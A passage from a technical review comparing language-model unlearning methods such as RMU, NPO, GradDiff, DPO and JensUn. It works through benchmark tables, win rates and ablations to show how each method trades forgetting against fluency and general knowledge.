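A collapse could leave multiple-choice scores unchanged. Suppose three tokens have logits of 8, 5 and 2. Their probabilities are 0.95, 0.05 and 0.002, so a model that samples its words will nearly always pick the first. If every logit shrinks to a tenth of its value, the probabilities become 0.44, 0.32 and 0.24, and the model picks a wrong token more than half the time. With a real vocabulary of over 100,000 tokens, the correct one would have a very small probability. But the order of the tokens hasn't changed, so a program that compares the logits of A, B, C and D would still choose the same letter.

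Uniform shrinking keeps tokens in the same order, so a model that always picks its most likely token would write exactly the same text as before. If the tests use this method, as they often do, the collapse must also have moved wrong tokens above right ones.

It isn't surprising that training with an output loss alters the final layers. Any change that makes the forget text less likely lowers NPO's forget loss, and changing the final layers does this easily, but all other text passes through those layers too. NPO's gradient shrinks once the probabilities have dropped, which limits how far the model changes but doesn't direct the changes away from other text. RMU leaves the layers above its target layer untouched, including the one that produces the logits, so ordinary text gets normal logits as long as its activations at the target layer stay normal.

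This explanation fits the scores, but the logits don't prove it. The collapse might cause the bad writing, or damage lower in the model might cause both. To find out which, someone would have to restore the logits and see whether the writing recovered.

Writing nonsense is also not a fault in itself. In an example from Fan and colleagues, the RMU and NPO models both chose the same wrong letter for a hazardous question, and both wrote gibberish when asked to answer in words. RMU's advantage is that it breaks the model's writing mostly on the forget text.

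### Win rates and repetition

IFEval and GSM8K check narrow things. For ordinary chat, the best evidence comes from *Unlearning That Lasts*, which measures how the unlearned model's replies to AlpacaEval prompts compare with the original model's. A judge model grades both replies from 1 to 10, and the win rate is

$$\text{WR} = \frac{\text{wins} + 0.5 \times \text{ties}}{\text{wins} + \text{losses} + \text{ties}}$$

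The original model scores 50% by definition, and 50% is also the ideal score after unlearning, which shouldn't improve a model's writing. A second measure, called repetitiveness, is the entropy of the two- and three-word sequences in the replies. Higher scores are better despite the name, and a model that repeats one token forever scores 0.

The forget set here consists of 100 questions on minor historical topics, such as the Salem witch trials and the fishing disputes known as the Cod Wars. The forgetting column in the table uses a strict measure, the share of questions that Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct still answered correctly in at least one of many rephrasings.

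| Method | Still answers, % | MMLU, % | Repetitiveness score | Win rate, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76 | 59.6 | 637 | 50 |
| GA | 0 | 23.4 | 0 | 0 |
| GradDiff | 2 | 57.5 | 442 | 22 |
| NPO | 6 | 57.6 | 447 | 27 |
| SimNPO | 32 | 57.7 | 101 | 10 |
| RMU | 12 | 49.6 | 618 | 37 |
| DPO | 32 | 58.5 | 628 | 42 |
| KL-Div | 1 | 58.1 | 600 | 36 |
| JensUn | 0 | 57.7 | 625 | 48 |

RMU scores eight points lower than GradDiff, NPO and SimNPO on MMLU, but it does better than all three on both measures of written replies. Choosing among these four methods by MMLU would therefore mean picking one that produces worse written replies than RMU.

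The paper recommends against using MMLU to judge utility. In its example, the GradDiff model lost only two points on MMLU but lost most of its comparisons with the original model, largely because it kept repeating single tokens. In a second experiment, Phi-3-Mini was trained to forget ten famous people. Plain gradient ascent lowered its MMLU score only from 63.4% to 57.2%, but left it with a win rate of 1%.

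With 100 prompts, the standard error of the difference between two win rates is about six or seven points, so RMU's 15-point lead over GradDiff is probably real, but its 10-point lead over NPO could be due to chance. The repetitiveness scores make chance less likely, since RMU's 618 is close to the original model's 637 and NPO's 447 is not. However, RMU also forgot less than GradDiff and NPO, and further unlearning to reach 6% or 2% would presumably have made its answers worse. This problem doesn't affect the comparison with SimNPO, which forgot less than RMU and wrote much worse.

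Doubling training from 200 to 400 steps left RMU's win rate almost unchanged, at 36%, while GradDiff's fell from 22% to 15%. The seven-point drop is within the noise, but it is consistent with RMU having a stopping point that gradient ascent lacks.

A win rate of 37% is still low, and Li and colleagues found only slight losses for RMU in their MT-Bench grades. This task may have been harder for RMU because the 3-billion-parameter model is less than half the size of Zephyr-7B and was trained to forget short factual answers instead of scientific papers. Direct comparison with the original reply may also reveal faults that don't show up in a grade out of ten.

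### Methods that forget through the outputs and still write well

The last three rows of that table suggest that a method can preserve a model's writing without working on its activations. DPO, KL-Div and JensUn all train the model's outputs, and all three roughly match or beat RMU's win rate. Unlike gradient ascent, they give the model a target output to learn.

For each forget question, direct preference optimization (DPO) raises the probability of a refusal relative to that of the original answer. Fan and colleagues found that DPO's scores on IFEval and GSM8K stayed comparable to the original model's. Earlier work had missed this strength because DPO looks no better than the output-loss methods on MMLU. A refusal is an ordinary English sentence, so learning it needn't disturb the model's grammar.

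DPO's drawback is that it forgets less than RMU, leaving 32% of the history questions answerable compared with RMU's 12%. In the twelve-method comparison, the refusal methods forgot much less than the others when scored by the answer letter chosen, presumably because a model trained to write "I don't know" can often still pick the right option. IDK+AP also teaches refusals but kept much less utility than DPO. Fan and colleagues attribute this to its stricter loss, which forces up the probability of refusing.

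JensUn doesn't have DPO's problem with forgetting. It trains the model to reply "No idea" using the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a bounded measure of the distance between two probability distributions. KL-Div uses the same idea with an unbounded measure. If q is the probability the model currently gives to the right refusal token, the sizes of the two gradients on the logits are

$$\text{KL-Div:}\;\; 2(1-q) \qquad\qquad \text{JensUn:}\;\; q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}$$

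At the start, the model has not yet been trained to answer "No idea", so the probability q that it begins its answer this way is tiny. With q = 0.001, the gradient is 1.998 for KL-Div and 0.007 for JensUn. The retain loss is still zero at that point, so it does not counteract the first updates. KL-Div therefore makes large changes in its first steps, and its win rate never recovers. JensUn makes small changes at first, and its forget and retain losses grow together.

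RMU has the same imbalance as KL-Div, with the forget push largest when the retain push is zero. This may explain why their win rates are almost the same, 37% and 36%, but one pair of numbers isn't enough evidence to establish that.

In *Unlearning That Lasts*, only 4.2% of 4,000 answers to related retain questions contained a refusal or broken text, so training the model to reply "No idea" rarely led it to refuse on these questions.

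GradDiff and NPO can also preserve a model's writing ability with careful tuning. In *Learning What to Forget*, Yüce, Nikolaou and Flammarion (2026) ran an automated search over each method's settings, starting from the recommended ones. The search used a proxy for forgetting and retention that takes little compute, so it didn't select for good chat. The next table compares their win rates with the earlier ones, in per cent. LPF is the set of history questions, and RWKU is the task of forgetting ten famous people.

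| Method | LPF, Llama-3.2-3B, *Unlearning That Lasts* | RWKU, Phi-3-Mini, *Unlearning That Lasts* | TOFU, Llama-3.1-8B, Yüce and colleagues | RWKU, Phi-3-Mini, Yüce and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 22 | 42 | 48 | 43 |
| NPO | 27 | 48 | 48.5 | 33.5 |
| SimNPO | 10 | 47 | 50.5 | 45.5 |
| DPO | 42 | 20 | 38.5 | 43 |
| JensUn | 48 | 52 | 11 | 46.5 |
| RMU | 37 | not run | 50.5 | not run |

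On TOFU, models unlearned with GradDiff, NPO, SimNPO and RMU all write about as well as the original model, so output losses don't necessarily damage a model's writing. SimNPO was the worst of the six methods in one experiment and tied for best in another, while JensUn got worse, dropping from 48% to 11%. NPO scored 48% and 33.5% on the same benchmark with the same model. A ranking from any single such experiment is therefore weak evidence about the methods themselves.

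However, the methods forgot very different amounts in these TOFU runs. Relative to the original, RMU cut the strict forget score by 87%, SimNPO by 69%, NPO by 48% and GradDiff by 40%. The results show that GradDiff and NPO can stay fluent at moderate forgetting, but not whether they could at RMU's level. The baseline is also lenient, because the win rate compares each method with a model already weakened by preparation for TOFU.

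The strongest evidence against RMU in the same experiment comes from ATWU, an output loss that Yüce and colleagues propose themselves. It learns which tokens of a forget text carry the unwanted information, such as names and dates, and applies a form of gradient ascent mainly to those. It also weakens the push on each token as its probability falls. ATWU reduced the forget score by 95%, more than RMU did, and its free-form answers were at least as good, with a win rate of 58%. Its MMLU score was slightly higher. Each result comes from a single run, and Yüce and colleagues had an incentive to tune their own method well. Still, the results suggest that a lot of the harm in ordinary gradient ascent comes from lowering the probability of words like "the" and "was", which every text needs.

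GradDiff's result on RWKU also deserves some weight because that benchmark needs no preparatory fine-tuning. GradDiff cut the forget score by 82% and still had a win rate of 43%, but it lost 37% of its performance on related retain questions. RMU was not run on the same task, so that loss can't be compared with RMU's.

### Longer and harder tasks

All these tests are short. GSM8K solutions usually take a few sentences, IFEval gives the model one request at a time, and *Unlearning That Lasts* tests only single questions, on models of up to 8 billion parameters. MT-Bench, which Li and colleagues used, adds only one follow-up turn. None of the experiments above has the model call a search engine, edit files or carry out a plan with many steps, though people now use models for all of these.

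Short tests could easily miss damage that matters in long reasoning and tool use. Suppose unlearning adds a 0.05% chance per token that the model derails beyond recovery. It would still finish a 200-token arithmetic solution 90% of the time, but a 10,000-token chain of reasoning less than 1% of the time. Real models sometimes notice and correct their mistakes, so the true loss would be smaller, but a good GSM8K score is little evidence that long reasoning is intact. Tool use is also vulnerable to small errors, because a program that expects a command in an exact format may reject one with a single wrong character.

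Reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so removed knowledge can resurface there even when it is absent from the final answer. Fan and colleagues cite separate work on unlearning for such models, but their own comparison of twelve methods uses a conventional chat model.

People did not grade most of these replies either. Fan and colleagues list their reliance on automatic measures as a limitation, and suggest human evaluation for qualities such as whether a model's expressed confidence matches its knowledge. An unlearned model that gives wrong answers fluently and confidently could pass IFEval and score reasonably well with an AI judge.

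## Experiments on invented biographies and memorised texts

RMU's best results come from removing a whole subject, such as the biology behind weapons. Privacy and copyright requests are narrower. Someone may want one person's details or one publisher's book removed from a model without losing very similar details and books. TOFU imitates such requests with invented author biographies, and MUSE does so with BBC articles and the Harry Potter books. On these benchmarks RMU sometimes preserves more than NPO, but the result depends on the model, the measure and how much each method removes.

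### Why a narrow target is harder for RMU

Fan and colleagues distinguish removing a capability, as WMDP requires, from removing particular pieces of data. In the usual WMDP set-up, the forget and retain texts differ in both subject and format, so their activations probably differ a lot, starting in the early layers. In TOFU, both sets contain questions and answers about invented authors. A phrase like "The author was born in" can occur in both, with only the name and the birthplace differing.

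The earlier 2×2 matrix example shows what this similarity can cost. There, the forget token entered as (1, 0) and the retain token as (0.5, 1), and weights no larger than 5.2 sent the first to its target, (3.9, 5.2), while leaving the second in place. Suppose the retain token enters as (1, 0.1) instead, almost the same as the forget token. Only these weights now bring both losses to zero:

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 3.9 & -29 \\ 5.2 & -51 \end{pmatrix}$$

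The layer has to magnify a tiny difference between the forget and retain tokens, which also distorts its outputs for other inputs. A harmless token that enters as (1, 0.2) comes out at (−1.9, −5.0), even though it is less similar to the forget token than the retain token is. Real activations have thousands of entries, so two authors should be easier to tell apart, but the problem should be similar. This would also fit Doshi and Stickland's finding that RMU lost its general advantage when the forget and retain sets both came from Wikipedia.

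Overlap also affects output-loss methods. In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) point out that these methods normally unlearn every word of a document, including words like "that" and "she". Their alternative uses two assistant models, one trained on all the data and one only on the retain set. It applies gradient ascent to tokens where the two models' predictions differ by more than a threshold, and to the two tokens on each side. On MUSE-News, this gave a retained-knowledge score of 0.20 at almost complete forgetting, compared with 0.17 for GradDiff and 0.55 before unlearning. The gain is modest, so choosing the right tokens doesn't prevent most of the damage on this benchmark. Wan and colleagues did not test RMU.

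The ideal outcome also differs. A developer removing virology knowledge may accept a model that writes nonsense about viruses. A model retrained without one of TOFU's fictional authors would still write a fluent guess about that author, so RMU is at a disadvantage on any test that uses the retrained model as its standard.

### Extraction strength on TOFU

Several TOFU comparisons use a measure called extraction strength. Dorna and colleagues define it for an answer of n tokens as essentially

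$$\text{ES} = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

where k is the smallest number of tokens from the start of the answer that someone must supply before the model completes the rest word for word. If a model needs the first 5 tokens of a 20-token answer, its extraction strength is 0.75. After unlearning, the score should be low on the forget set and high on the retain set.

Dorna and colleagues compared twelve measures of forgetting, and extraction strength was the most reliable overall. One of their tests used 60 models, half of which had learned the material. Given one model that had learned it and one that hadn't, extraction strength ranked them correctly 92% of the time.

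The score is a very strict measure of retained knowledge. If the model gets only the fifteenth of 20 tokens wrong, the prompt has to include the first 15 tokens, and the score is 0.25 even though the model got 19 tokens right. A model that knows a fact but now phrases it differently can therefore lose most of its score.

Wang and colleagues, who developed the G-effect, compared unlearning methods on TOFU, using a KL penalty on retain text with each one. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B. "Utility" is TOFU's utility score, and "reweighted GA" is their probability-weighted version of gradient ascent.

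| Method | Retained ES, 5% task | Forget ES, 5% task | Utility, 5% task | Retained ES, 10% task | Forget ES, 10% task | Utility, 10% task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| GA | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| NPO | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.53 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.51 |
| RMU | 0.13 | 0.00 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.02 | 0.59 |
| Reweighted GA | 0.47 | 0.01 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.03 | 0.62 |

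On the 10% task, RMU retained twice as much as NPO and also forgot more, so it is clearly better even without matching the two on forgetting. GA retained nothing, despite the KL penalty. But reweighted GA, which is also an output-loss method, retained far more than RMU at nearly the same level of forgetting.

RMU lost 69% of its retained extraction strength on this task but only 7% of its utility score. Much of the difference is probably because extraction strength is a strict measure, and the model may still know many facts that it no longer recites in their original wording.

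Wang and colleagues judge NPO better than RMU overall, except on the 10% task with Llama-2-7B. Their evidence for the 5% task on that model is thin. NPO leads in retained extraction strength on the original wording, 0.17 to 0.13, but the two tie at 0.13 on rephrased answers, and RMU has stronger forgetting and higher utility. NPO comes closer to the retrained model on TOFU's forget-quality test, though both methods fail it by a wide margin.

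Even NPO's small lead may come from a mistake in the table. On the 1% task, all four of RMU's extraction scores for Llama-2-7B match those for Phi-1.5 to four decimal places. Phi-1.5 is a much smaller model that started at 0.44, compared with 0.83 for Llama-2-7B, so the match is almost certainly a copying error. On the 5% task, RMU's score on rephrased retain answers is again identical for the two models, and its score on the original wording is 0.2162 for Phi-1.5 and 0.1262 for Llama-2-7B, the same number with the first two decimal digits swapped. If Llama's true score were 0.2162, RMU would lead NPO there too. The 10% results have no such coincidences, so they deserve the most weight.

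RMU's results were less favourable on Phi-1.5. On the 10% task, the model retained an extraction strength of only 0.03 after RMU and 0.09 after NPO, and its utility fell from 0.52 to 0.32 with RMU and 0.39 with NPO. On the 5% task, the model retained more extraction strength after RMU than after NPO (0.22 against 0.09) but had lower utility (0.27 against 0.38).

All of these runs modified Li and colleagues' original RMU. The KL penalty replaced its usual retain loss, and on Llama the random target was at layer 21 with a steering coefficient of 2. The comparison is therefore better evidence about RMU's forget loss than about the whole method.

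### A ranking that changes with the formula

Dorna and colleagues ran eight methods on the 10% task with Llama-3.2-1B, allowing each method 27 tuning trials. They scored each method from 0 to 1 on forgetting, privacy and utility. The forgetting score combines four measures of memorisation, including extraction strength. The privacy score is high when membership inference attacks, which try to detect whether a text was in the training data, give similar results on the unlearned and retrained models. The overall score is the harmonic mean of all three.

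| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Overall | Overall without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.01 | 0.87 |
| Retrained model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

SimNPO comes first and RMU a close second when all three scores count. Without privacy, GradDiff moves from last place to first, NPO comes fourth, RMU fifth and SimNPO sixth. (The retrained model's 0.47 follows from the same formula. The published table repeats 0.58, which includes privacy.)

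Under the second formula, the retrained model would rank below six of the eight methods. The formula rewards methods for forgetting more than retraining would achieve, so it is a poor guide for privacy requests. It is more reasonable for hazardous knowledge, where excess forgetting is acceptable.

The tuning rule also affects the ranking. Dorna and colleagues chose each method's settings by forgetting and utility alone, because the privacy score requires a retrained model that a developer wouldn't have. This is realistic, but it favours settings that forget strongly, and the main ranking then penalises methods for forgetting too much. With gentler settings, GradDiff or NPO might have ranked much higher, so RMU's second place partly depends on which settings the search selected for the other methods.

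RMU also has the lowest utility of all eight methods, but this score combines TOFU's usual utility score with a gibberish detector's rating of how fluently the model replies to prompts about the forgotten authors. RMU scrambles the model's processing of those prompts. A model with perfect TOFU utility but a fluency score of 0.44 would also get RMU's score of 0.61. Dorna and colleagues do not report the two parts separately for each method, so it's unclear how much knowledge outside the forget set RMU destroyed.

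The settings may also have worsened RMU's results. The search covered its learning rate, layer and steering coefficient but not its retain weight. Dorna and colleagues' formula for RMU weights the forget and retain losses equally, whereas Li and colleagues gave the retain loss a weight of 1,200 on Zephyr-7B. In the TOFU experiment by Yüce and colleagues, the quality of a tuned RMU model's writing was about the same as before unlearning, so RMU doesn't always have poor utility on this benchmark.

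### Removing Harry Potter and the news

RMU does better on MUSE-Books, at least when it removes about as much as retraining would. The next table combines experiments by Ling and colleagues with separate RMU and NPO runs by Yan, Liu and Jiang (2025), in *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning*. All scores run from 0 to 100. The first two score columns should fall to about the retrained model's level, and the last should stay high.

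| Experiment | Model | Recites the books | Answers questions about them | Retained knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling and colleagues | Before unlearning | 99.8 | 59.4 | 66.9 |
| | Retrained | 14.2 | 29.2 | 69.1 |
| | GA with KL penalty | 16.0 | 21.9 | 37.2 |
| | NPO with KL penalty | 17.0 | 25.0 | 44.6 |
| | RMU | 17.7 | 26.9 | 53.2 |
| | RMU, another result | 45.6 | 47.8 | 64.9 |
| Yan and colleagues | NPO with retain training | 0.0 | 0.0 | 30.3 |
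| | RMU | 0.4 | 10.9 | 14.9 |
| | RMU-LAT | 1.0 | 6.0 | 46.4 |

In the main comparison by Ling and colleagues, GA, NPO and RMU all reduced recitation to nearly the retrained model's level. RMU scored 8.6 points higher than NPO and 16 points higher than GA on retained knowledge. It also forgot slightly less than both, so comparing the methods at equal levels of forgetting would probably narrow its lead, though it trailed NPO in forgetting by only 0.7 points for recitation and 1.9 for questions about the books. RMU's score on those questions was the closest of the three to the retrained model's.

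The GA and NPO scores in this comparison all have a zero in the second decimal place, as if rounded to one decimal place, while the RMU scores do not. The scores may therefore come from separate sets of runs, with different amounts of tuning.

Retained-knowledge scores can be misleading on their own. In the paper's other RMU result, the model lost only two points of retained knowledge, but its recitation score was still 45.6. Comparing only its retained-knowledge score of 64.9 with NPO's 44.6 would make RMU look far better than it is.

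Yan and colleagues removed much more than retraining would, and at that level of removal NPO retained twice as much as RMU. They attribute RMU's collapse to its random disturbance of the activations, but this can't be the whole explanation, because RMU-LAT also uses a random target and kept 46.4, more than NPO. Poor settings for plain RMU are a plausible alternative.

Taken together, the two experiments may mean that RMU does better near the retrained model's level and worse when pushed toward complete erasure. Testing this would require one team to run both methods over the whole range. For a copyright request, results near the retrained model's level matter more, since there is little reason to push a model below it.

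RMU did worse on MUSE-News, where it lowered recitation only from 58.4 to 52.6 and correct answers about the articles only from 63.9 to 61.1. It kept 53.2 of the original 55.2 points of retained knowledge, but that is to be expected of a model that has forgotten so little. NPO with a KL penalty lowered recitation to 26.9, correct answers to 49.0 and retained knowledge to 45.4. The closest match in forgetting was a run of RMU-LAT, which scored 32.2, 54.1 and 43.7 on the same three measures, so it forgot less than NPO and also retained less. The experiments by Ling and colleagues therefore provide no evidence in favour of a random target on this benchmark.

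### Models that have already lost general ability

Fan and colleagues found that the fine-tuning that prepares a model for TOFU or MUSE harms it before unlearning begins, lowering its IFEval scores. This is partly why they chose WMDP as their main benchmark. WMDP experiments start from ordinary released models, so any loss comes from the unlearning.

Suppose a chat model follows 70% of instructions correctly, then 40% after fine-tuning on TOFU and 38% after unlearning. Unlearning lowered the fine-tuned model's score by only two points. A method that harms instruction following might therefore seem safe only because fine-tuning had already removed much of that ability. Comparing two methods from the same starting point is still fair, but the differences between them may be smaller than they would be in a model that still followed instructions well.

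Unlearning might repair some of the harm from fine-tuning by partly undoing it. In the TOFU experiments by Wan and colleagues, GradDiff raised the model's truth ratio, which measures its preference for true answers over false ones, from 0.55 to 0.73 on real-world facts. The retain set contained only invented authors, so the model can't have learned those facts during unlearning. But the truth ratio could also have risen without any change in what the model knows.

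TOFU and MUSE are therefore most useful for measuring whether a method preserves what a model learned from neighbouring biographies, books or articles, but their results are weak evidence on whether RMU preserves instruction following.

### Whether the best objective depends on the target

The type of content being removed might explain why RMU works well for hazardous biology but erratically for biographies and news. Atil, Gupta and Passonneau (2026) argue for a broader version of this idea in *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions*. They compared removing hazardous knowledge with removing toxicity, the tendency to write abusive language, in four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters.

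When they reused their RMU-like loss for toxicity, toxicity fell by only 2–3%. To see why, they trained simple classifiers to detect toxic text from the activations at different layers of Llama-3.1-8B. The direction that marked toxicity changed a lot from layer to layer, so a change at one layer might leave toxicity intact at others. They then designed a loss that makes the activations on toxic text perpendicular to each layer's toxicity direction. Applying it at nine layers reduced toxicity by 6–24%.

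Their combined score multiplies success at forgetting by retained MMLU accuracy, after correcting multiple-choice results for guessing. A perfect score is 1, and the original model already scores above zero.

| Model | Hazardous knowledge, original | Hazardous knowledge, RMU | Toxicity, original | Toxicity, RMU | Toxicity, nine-layer loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
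| Mistral-7B | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.43 | 0.45 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

RMU's failure on toxicity is weak evidence because RMU also barely improved the hazardous-knowledge score in three of the four models. Its settings may have suited those models badly. The clearest evidence is from Mistral-7B, where RMU raised the hazardous-knowledge score from 0.28 to 0.40 but did not help with toxicity. Even on that model, the loss designed for toxicity improved the toxicity score by only 0.02.

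The best objective plausibly depends on what one wants to remove, but RMU could do badly on toxicity and on invented biographies for quite different reasons. Toxicity is a behaviour that occurs across all kinds of text, whereas an invented biography is a handful of facts. Atil and colleagues also did not test any output-loss method, so their results don't show whether gradient ascent or NPO would reduce toxicity with less loss of general utility.

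## Ablations: which part of the method protects utility

RMU differs from plain gradient ascent in at least four ways: it has a bounded random target, it adds a retain term that keeps activations on retain text near their original values, it trains only three layers, and it usually takes its retain text from Wikipedia. Finding out which of these preserves general utility requires ablations, which change one part of a method at a time, because comparisons of whole methods can't separate their effects. The ablations so far point mainly to the retain term, although the clearest ones used close relatives of RMU.

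### The retain term

Ling and colleagues varied the retain weight in RA², their method that moves activations on forget text toward those on similar retain text. RA² otherwise resembles RMU. Its forget loss is bounded, it trains four early layers of Zephyr-7B, and its retain term penalises squared distance from the original activations. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Setting | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
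|---|---|---|---|
| Retain weight 0 | 24.0 | 24.6 | 26.8 |
| Retain weight 80 | 27.3 | 28.0 | 55.3 |
| Retain weight 260 (default) | 29.3 | 27.3 | 56.6 |
| No forget term | 64.7 | 43.0 | 58.9 |

Without the retain term, the model did little better than guessing on every subject, so a bounded loss and a small number of trainable layers were not enough to protect its general abilities. A retain weight of 80 recovered 28.5 points on MMLU, and more than tripling that weight added only 1.3 more. The exact weight therefore seems to matter little once it is large enough.

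The evidence for RMU itself is less direct. Dang and colleagues kept α at 1,200 in all their experiments, so they didn't test the effect of other values. Wang and colleagues ran RMU's forget loss without a retain term and found that it hurt performance on other data about as much as GA did, which agrees with the RA² result.

The right retain weight also depends on the model. For RA², the retain weight was 26,000 times the forget weight on Zephyr-7B but only 1.3 times on Qwen3-8B. *Beyond Forgetting* used a retain weight of 1,200 on Zephyr-7B and 1 on Qwen2.5-7B for an RMU-like method. Activations differ in size between models, so a weight that works well for one may be far too high or too low for another.

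A retain term can't fully explain RMU's advantage, because GradDiff has one too and still scores four to six points lower on MMLU. But output-loss methods may need more careful tuning of this term than they usually get. *Beyond Forgetting* tuned the retain weights for GA, NPO and SimNPO, and chose values such as 60 for GA and 50 for NPO when the retain term was a KL penalty. GA then lost 4 to 6 points of MMLU, compared with 2.5 to 3.5 for the RMU-like method. NPO and SimNPO lost less than the RMU-like method, by 1 to 1.5 points. The search chose the settings with the best combination of WMDP and MMLU scores for each method and didn't match how much the methods forgot, so NPO may have kept more of its MMLU score partly because it forgot less.

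RMU's kind of retain term might still be better than the others. Ordinary training on retain text checks one number per token, the probability of the correct next token. Activation matching checks thousands, which leaves the model fewer ways to change unnoticed. Ling and colleagues combined three output losses with RA²'s activation matching and its pull toward retain activations:

| Forget loss | WMDP alone | MMLU alone | WMDP combined | MMLU combined |
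|---|---|---|---|---|
| GA | 31.6 | 36.9 | 28.4 | 57.0 |
| NPO | 29.9 | 54.2 | 29.8 | 57.3 |
| SimNPO | 31.4 | 52.5 | 30.2 | 57.1 |

The three methods began 17 points apart on MMLU and ended within 0.3 points of one another, slightly above RMU's 56.4 in related runs. Each combination also caused at least as much forgetting as the original method. This suggests that a model trained with an output loss can keep its general knowledge if the rest of the training protects it. However, the experiment added two things at once, so it can't show the effect of activation matching alone. All three combinations also scored close to RA² alone, so RA² may have produced most of the effect and the output loss little of it.

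Wang and colleagues got unstable results when they added activation matching to NPO, which suggests the opposite, though their low retain weight may partly explain the instability. Another possible reason is that activation matching works best when training can't change the layers above the matched one.

### The restriction to three layers

RMU freezes every layer above its target layer, so matching the original model's activations on retain data at the target layer also protects the final output. If a method trains the whole network, later layers can still change the output even when those activations match. The retain term and the layer restriction may therefore protect utility together in a way that neither would alone.

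There is little direct evidence on how the number of trained layers affects utility. Ling and colleagues trained only layer 7 in RA². MMLU stayed at 58.4%, but the WMDP biology score fell only from 63.7% to 63.2%. Training one layer preserved utility only because it barely changed what the model knew. A stronger forget weight or longer training might have made one layer sufficient, but the ablation kept the other settings fixed.

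Changing fewer weights doesn't seem to explain RMU's lead over output-loss methods. In the Gemma-2-2B experiment, every trained method changed the same weights, and RMU still came out ahead of NPO and of GA with retain terms. Memory use in Ling and colleagues' experiments suggests the same for Zephyr-7B. Their GradDiff runs used at most 17 GiB, but the model's 16-bit weights alone take up about 13.5 GiB, and a gradient for every weight would need that much again. GradDiff was therefore probably also training only a small part of the model, yet it scored well below RMU on MMLU.

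Neither experiment shows what would happen if RMU trained more layers. A good test would run RMU twice with the same target and retain term, once with three trainable layers and once with all layers up to the target layer. A third run could unfreeze the layers above the target layer while still matching activations there, to test whether freezing them matters.

### The length of the target and the layer it acts on

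Dang and colleagues varied RMU's target layer from 3 to 31 in Zephyr-7B, with the steering coefficient c fixed at 6.5. RMU removed knowledge well at layers 3 to 10 and poorly at layers 11 to 31, where the norms of activations on forget text were already above 6.5 and hardly changed during training.

A target shorter than the activations is hard to reach even though the loss pulls toward it, possibly because each layer adds its output to a running total. The three trained layers can make a short activation long by adding the same large vector to every forget token. To bring long activations down to a common short target, they have to cancel what the earlier layers have built up, which differs from token to token.

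Adaptive RMU avoids the problem by making the target five times as long as the original activation. Compared with standard RMU, it lowered average WMDP biology accuracy by a further 13.1% at layers 3 to 10 and 15.6% at layers 11 to 31. The reductions for cybersecurity were 3.6% and 9.6%. These averages measure forgetting, not utility. At layer 7, where both versions work, the gain in forgetting came with a loss of general knowledge:

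| Method at layer 7 | WMDP biology | WMDP cyber | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Zephyr-7B | 63.7 | 43.5 | 58.1 |
| RMU | 28.8 | 28.8 | 56.8 |
| Adaptive RMU | 23.7 | 26.5 | 55.0 |

Adaptive RMU is therefore better described as a stronger setting than as a gentler method. Dang and colleagues also chose its multiplier of 5 from four candidates but used the same RMU coefficient at every layer. The comparison shows that the target's length has to suit the layer, but not that adaptive scaling would beat a coefficient chosen separately for each layer.

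Experiments with larger values of c gave lower MMLU scores, but they kept α fixed, so they don't isolate the effect of the target's length. The pull on a forget token is proportional to its distance from the target, so doubling c roughly doubles the pull when the target is far away, which makes the retain term relatively weaker. Raising α in proportion to c would show whether long targets themselves lower MMLU scores.

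They also derive a formula for c, but it doesn't give the value that forgets best. It minimises the change that steering causes in the later layers' output, whereas unlearning needs that change to be large. If the later layers passed their input through unchanged, the formula would reduce to

$$c = h_0 \cdot u$$

With the earlier activation (1, 0) and direction (0.6, 0.8), c would be 0.6. The target would be (0.36, 0.48), the closest point to the original activation along that direction. The usual coefficient of 6.5 is more than ten times this value of c, so experimenters still have to find a good value by trial and error.

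None of these experiments compares a bounded target with an unbounded push at the same layer. They show that the size of the push matters, but not how much RMU gains from using a bounded target.

### The direction of the target

*Beyond Forgetting* tested whether the random direction matters by replacing it with directions that represent particular concepts. To find one, the researchers trained a simple classifier to distinguish the activations produced by two kinds of prompt, such as true and false answers. The classifier's weights, scaled to length 1, became the concept vector v. Their main method, Representational Addition, pulls each forget activation toward

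$$h_0(t) + c\,v$$

This has the same form as the targets of CUT and RSV. The retain text was WikiText, as in RMU. The table compares random and concept directions. All scores are percentages.

| Model and test | Test score: original | Random | Concept | MMLU: original | Random | Concept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B, TruthfulQA (single answer) | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 | 58.4 | 55.9 | 54.9 |
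| Zephyr-7B, naming capitals without instructions | 24.6 | 11.2 | 69.0 | 58.4 | 54.9 | 54.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, refusing harmless requests | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 63.8 | 62.7 | 62.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, GSM8K without examples | 10.1 | 6.8 | 47.2 | 71.8 | 69.0 | 58.7 |

In the first three rows, changing the direction made a difference of a point or less to MMLU. The sweep by Ling and colleagues from attraction to repulsion tells the same story, with MMLU between 56.7% and 57.3% at every angle. A random direction doesn't seem to be what preserves world knowledge. (The Qwen row isn't a fair comparison, because the random version removed only 5.6 points of hazardous knowledge and the concept version removed 22.8.)

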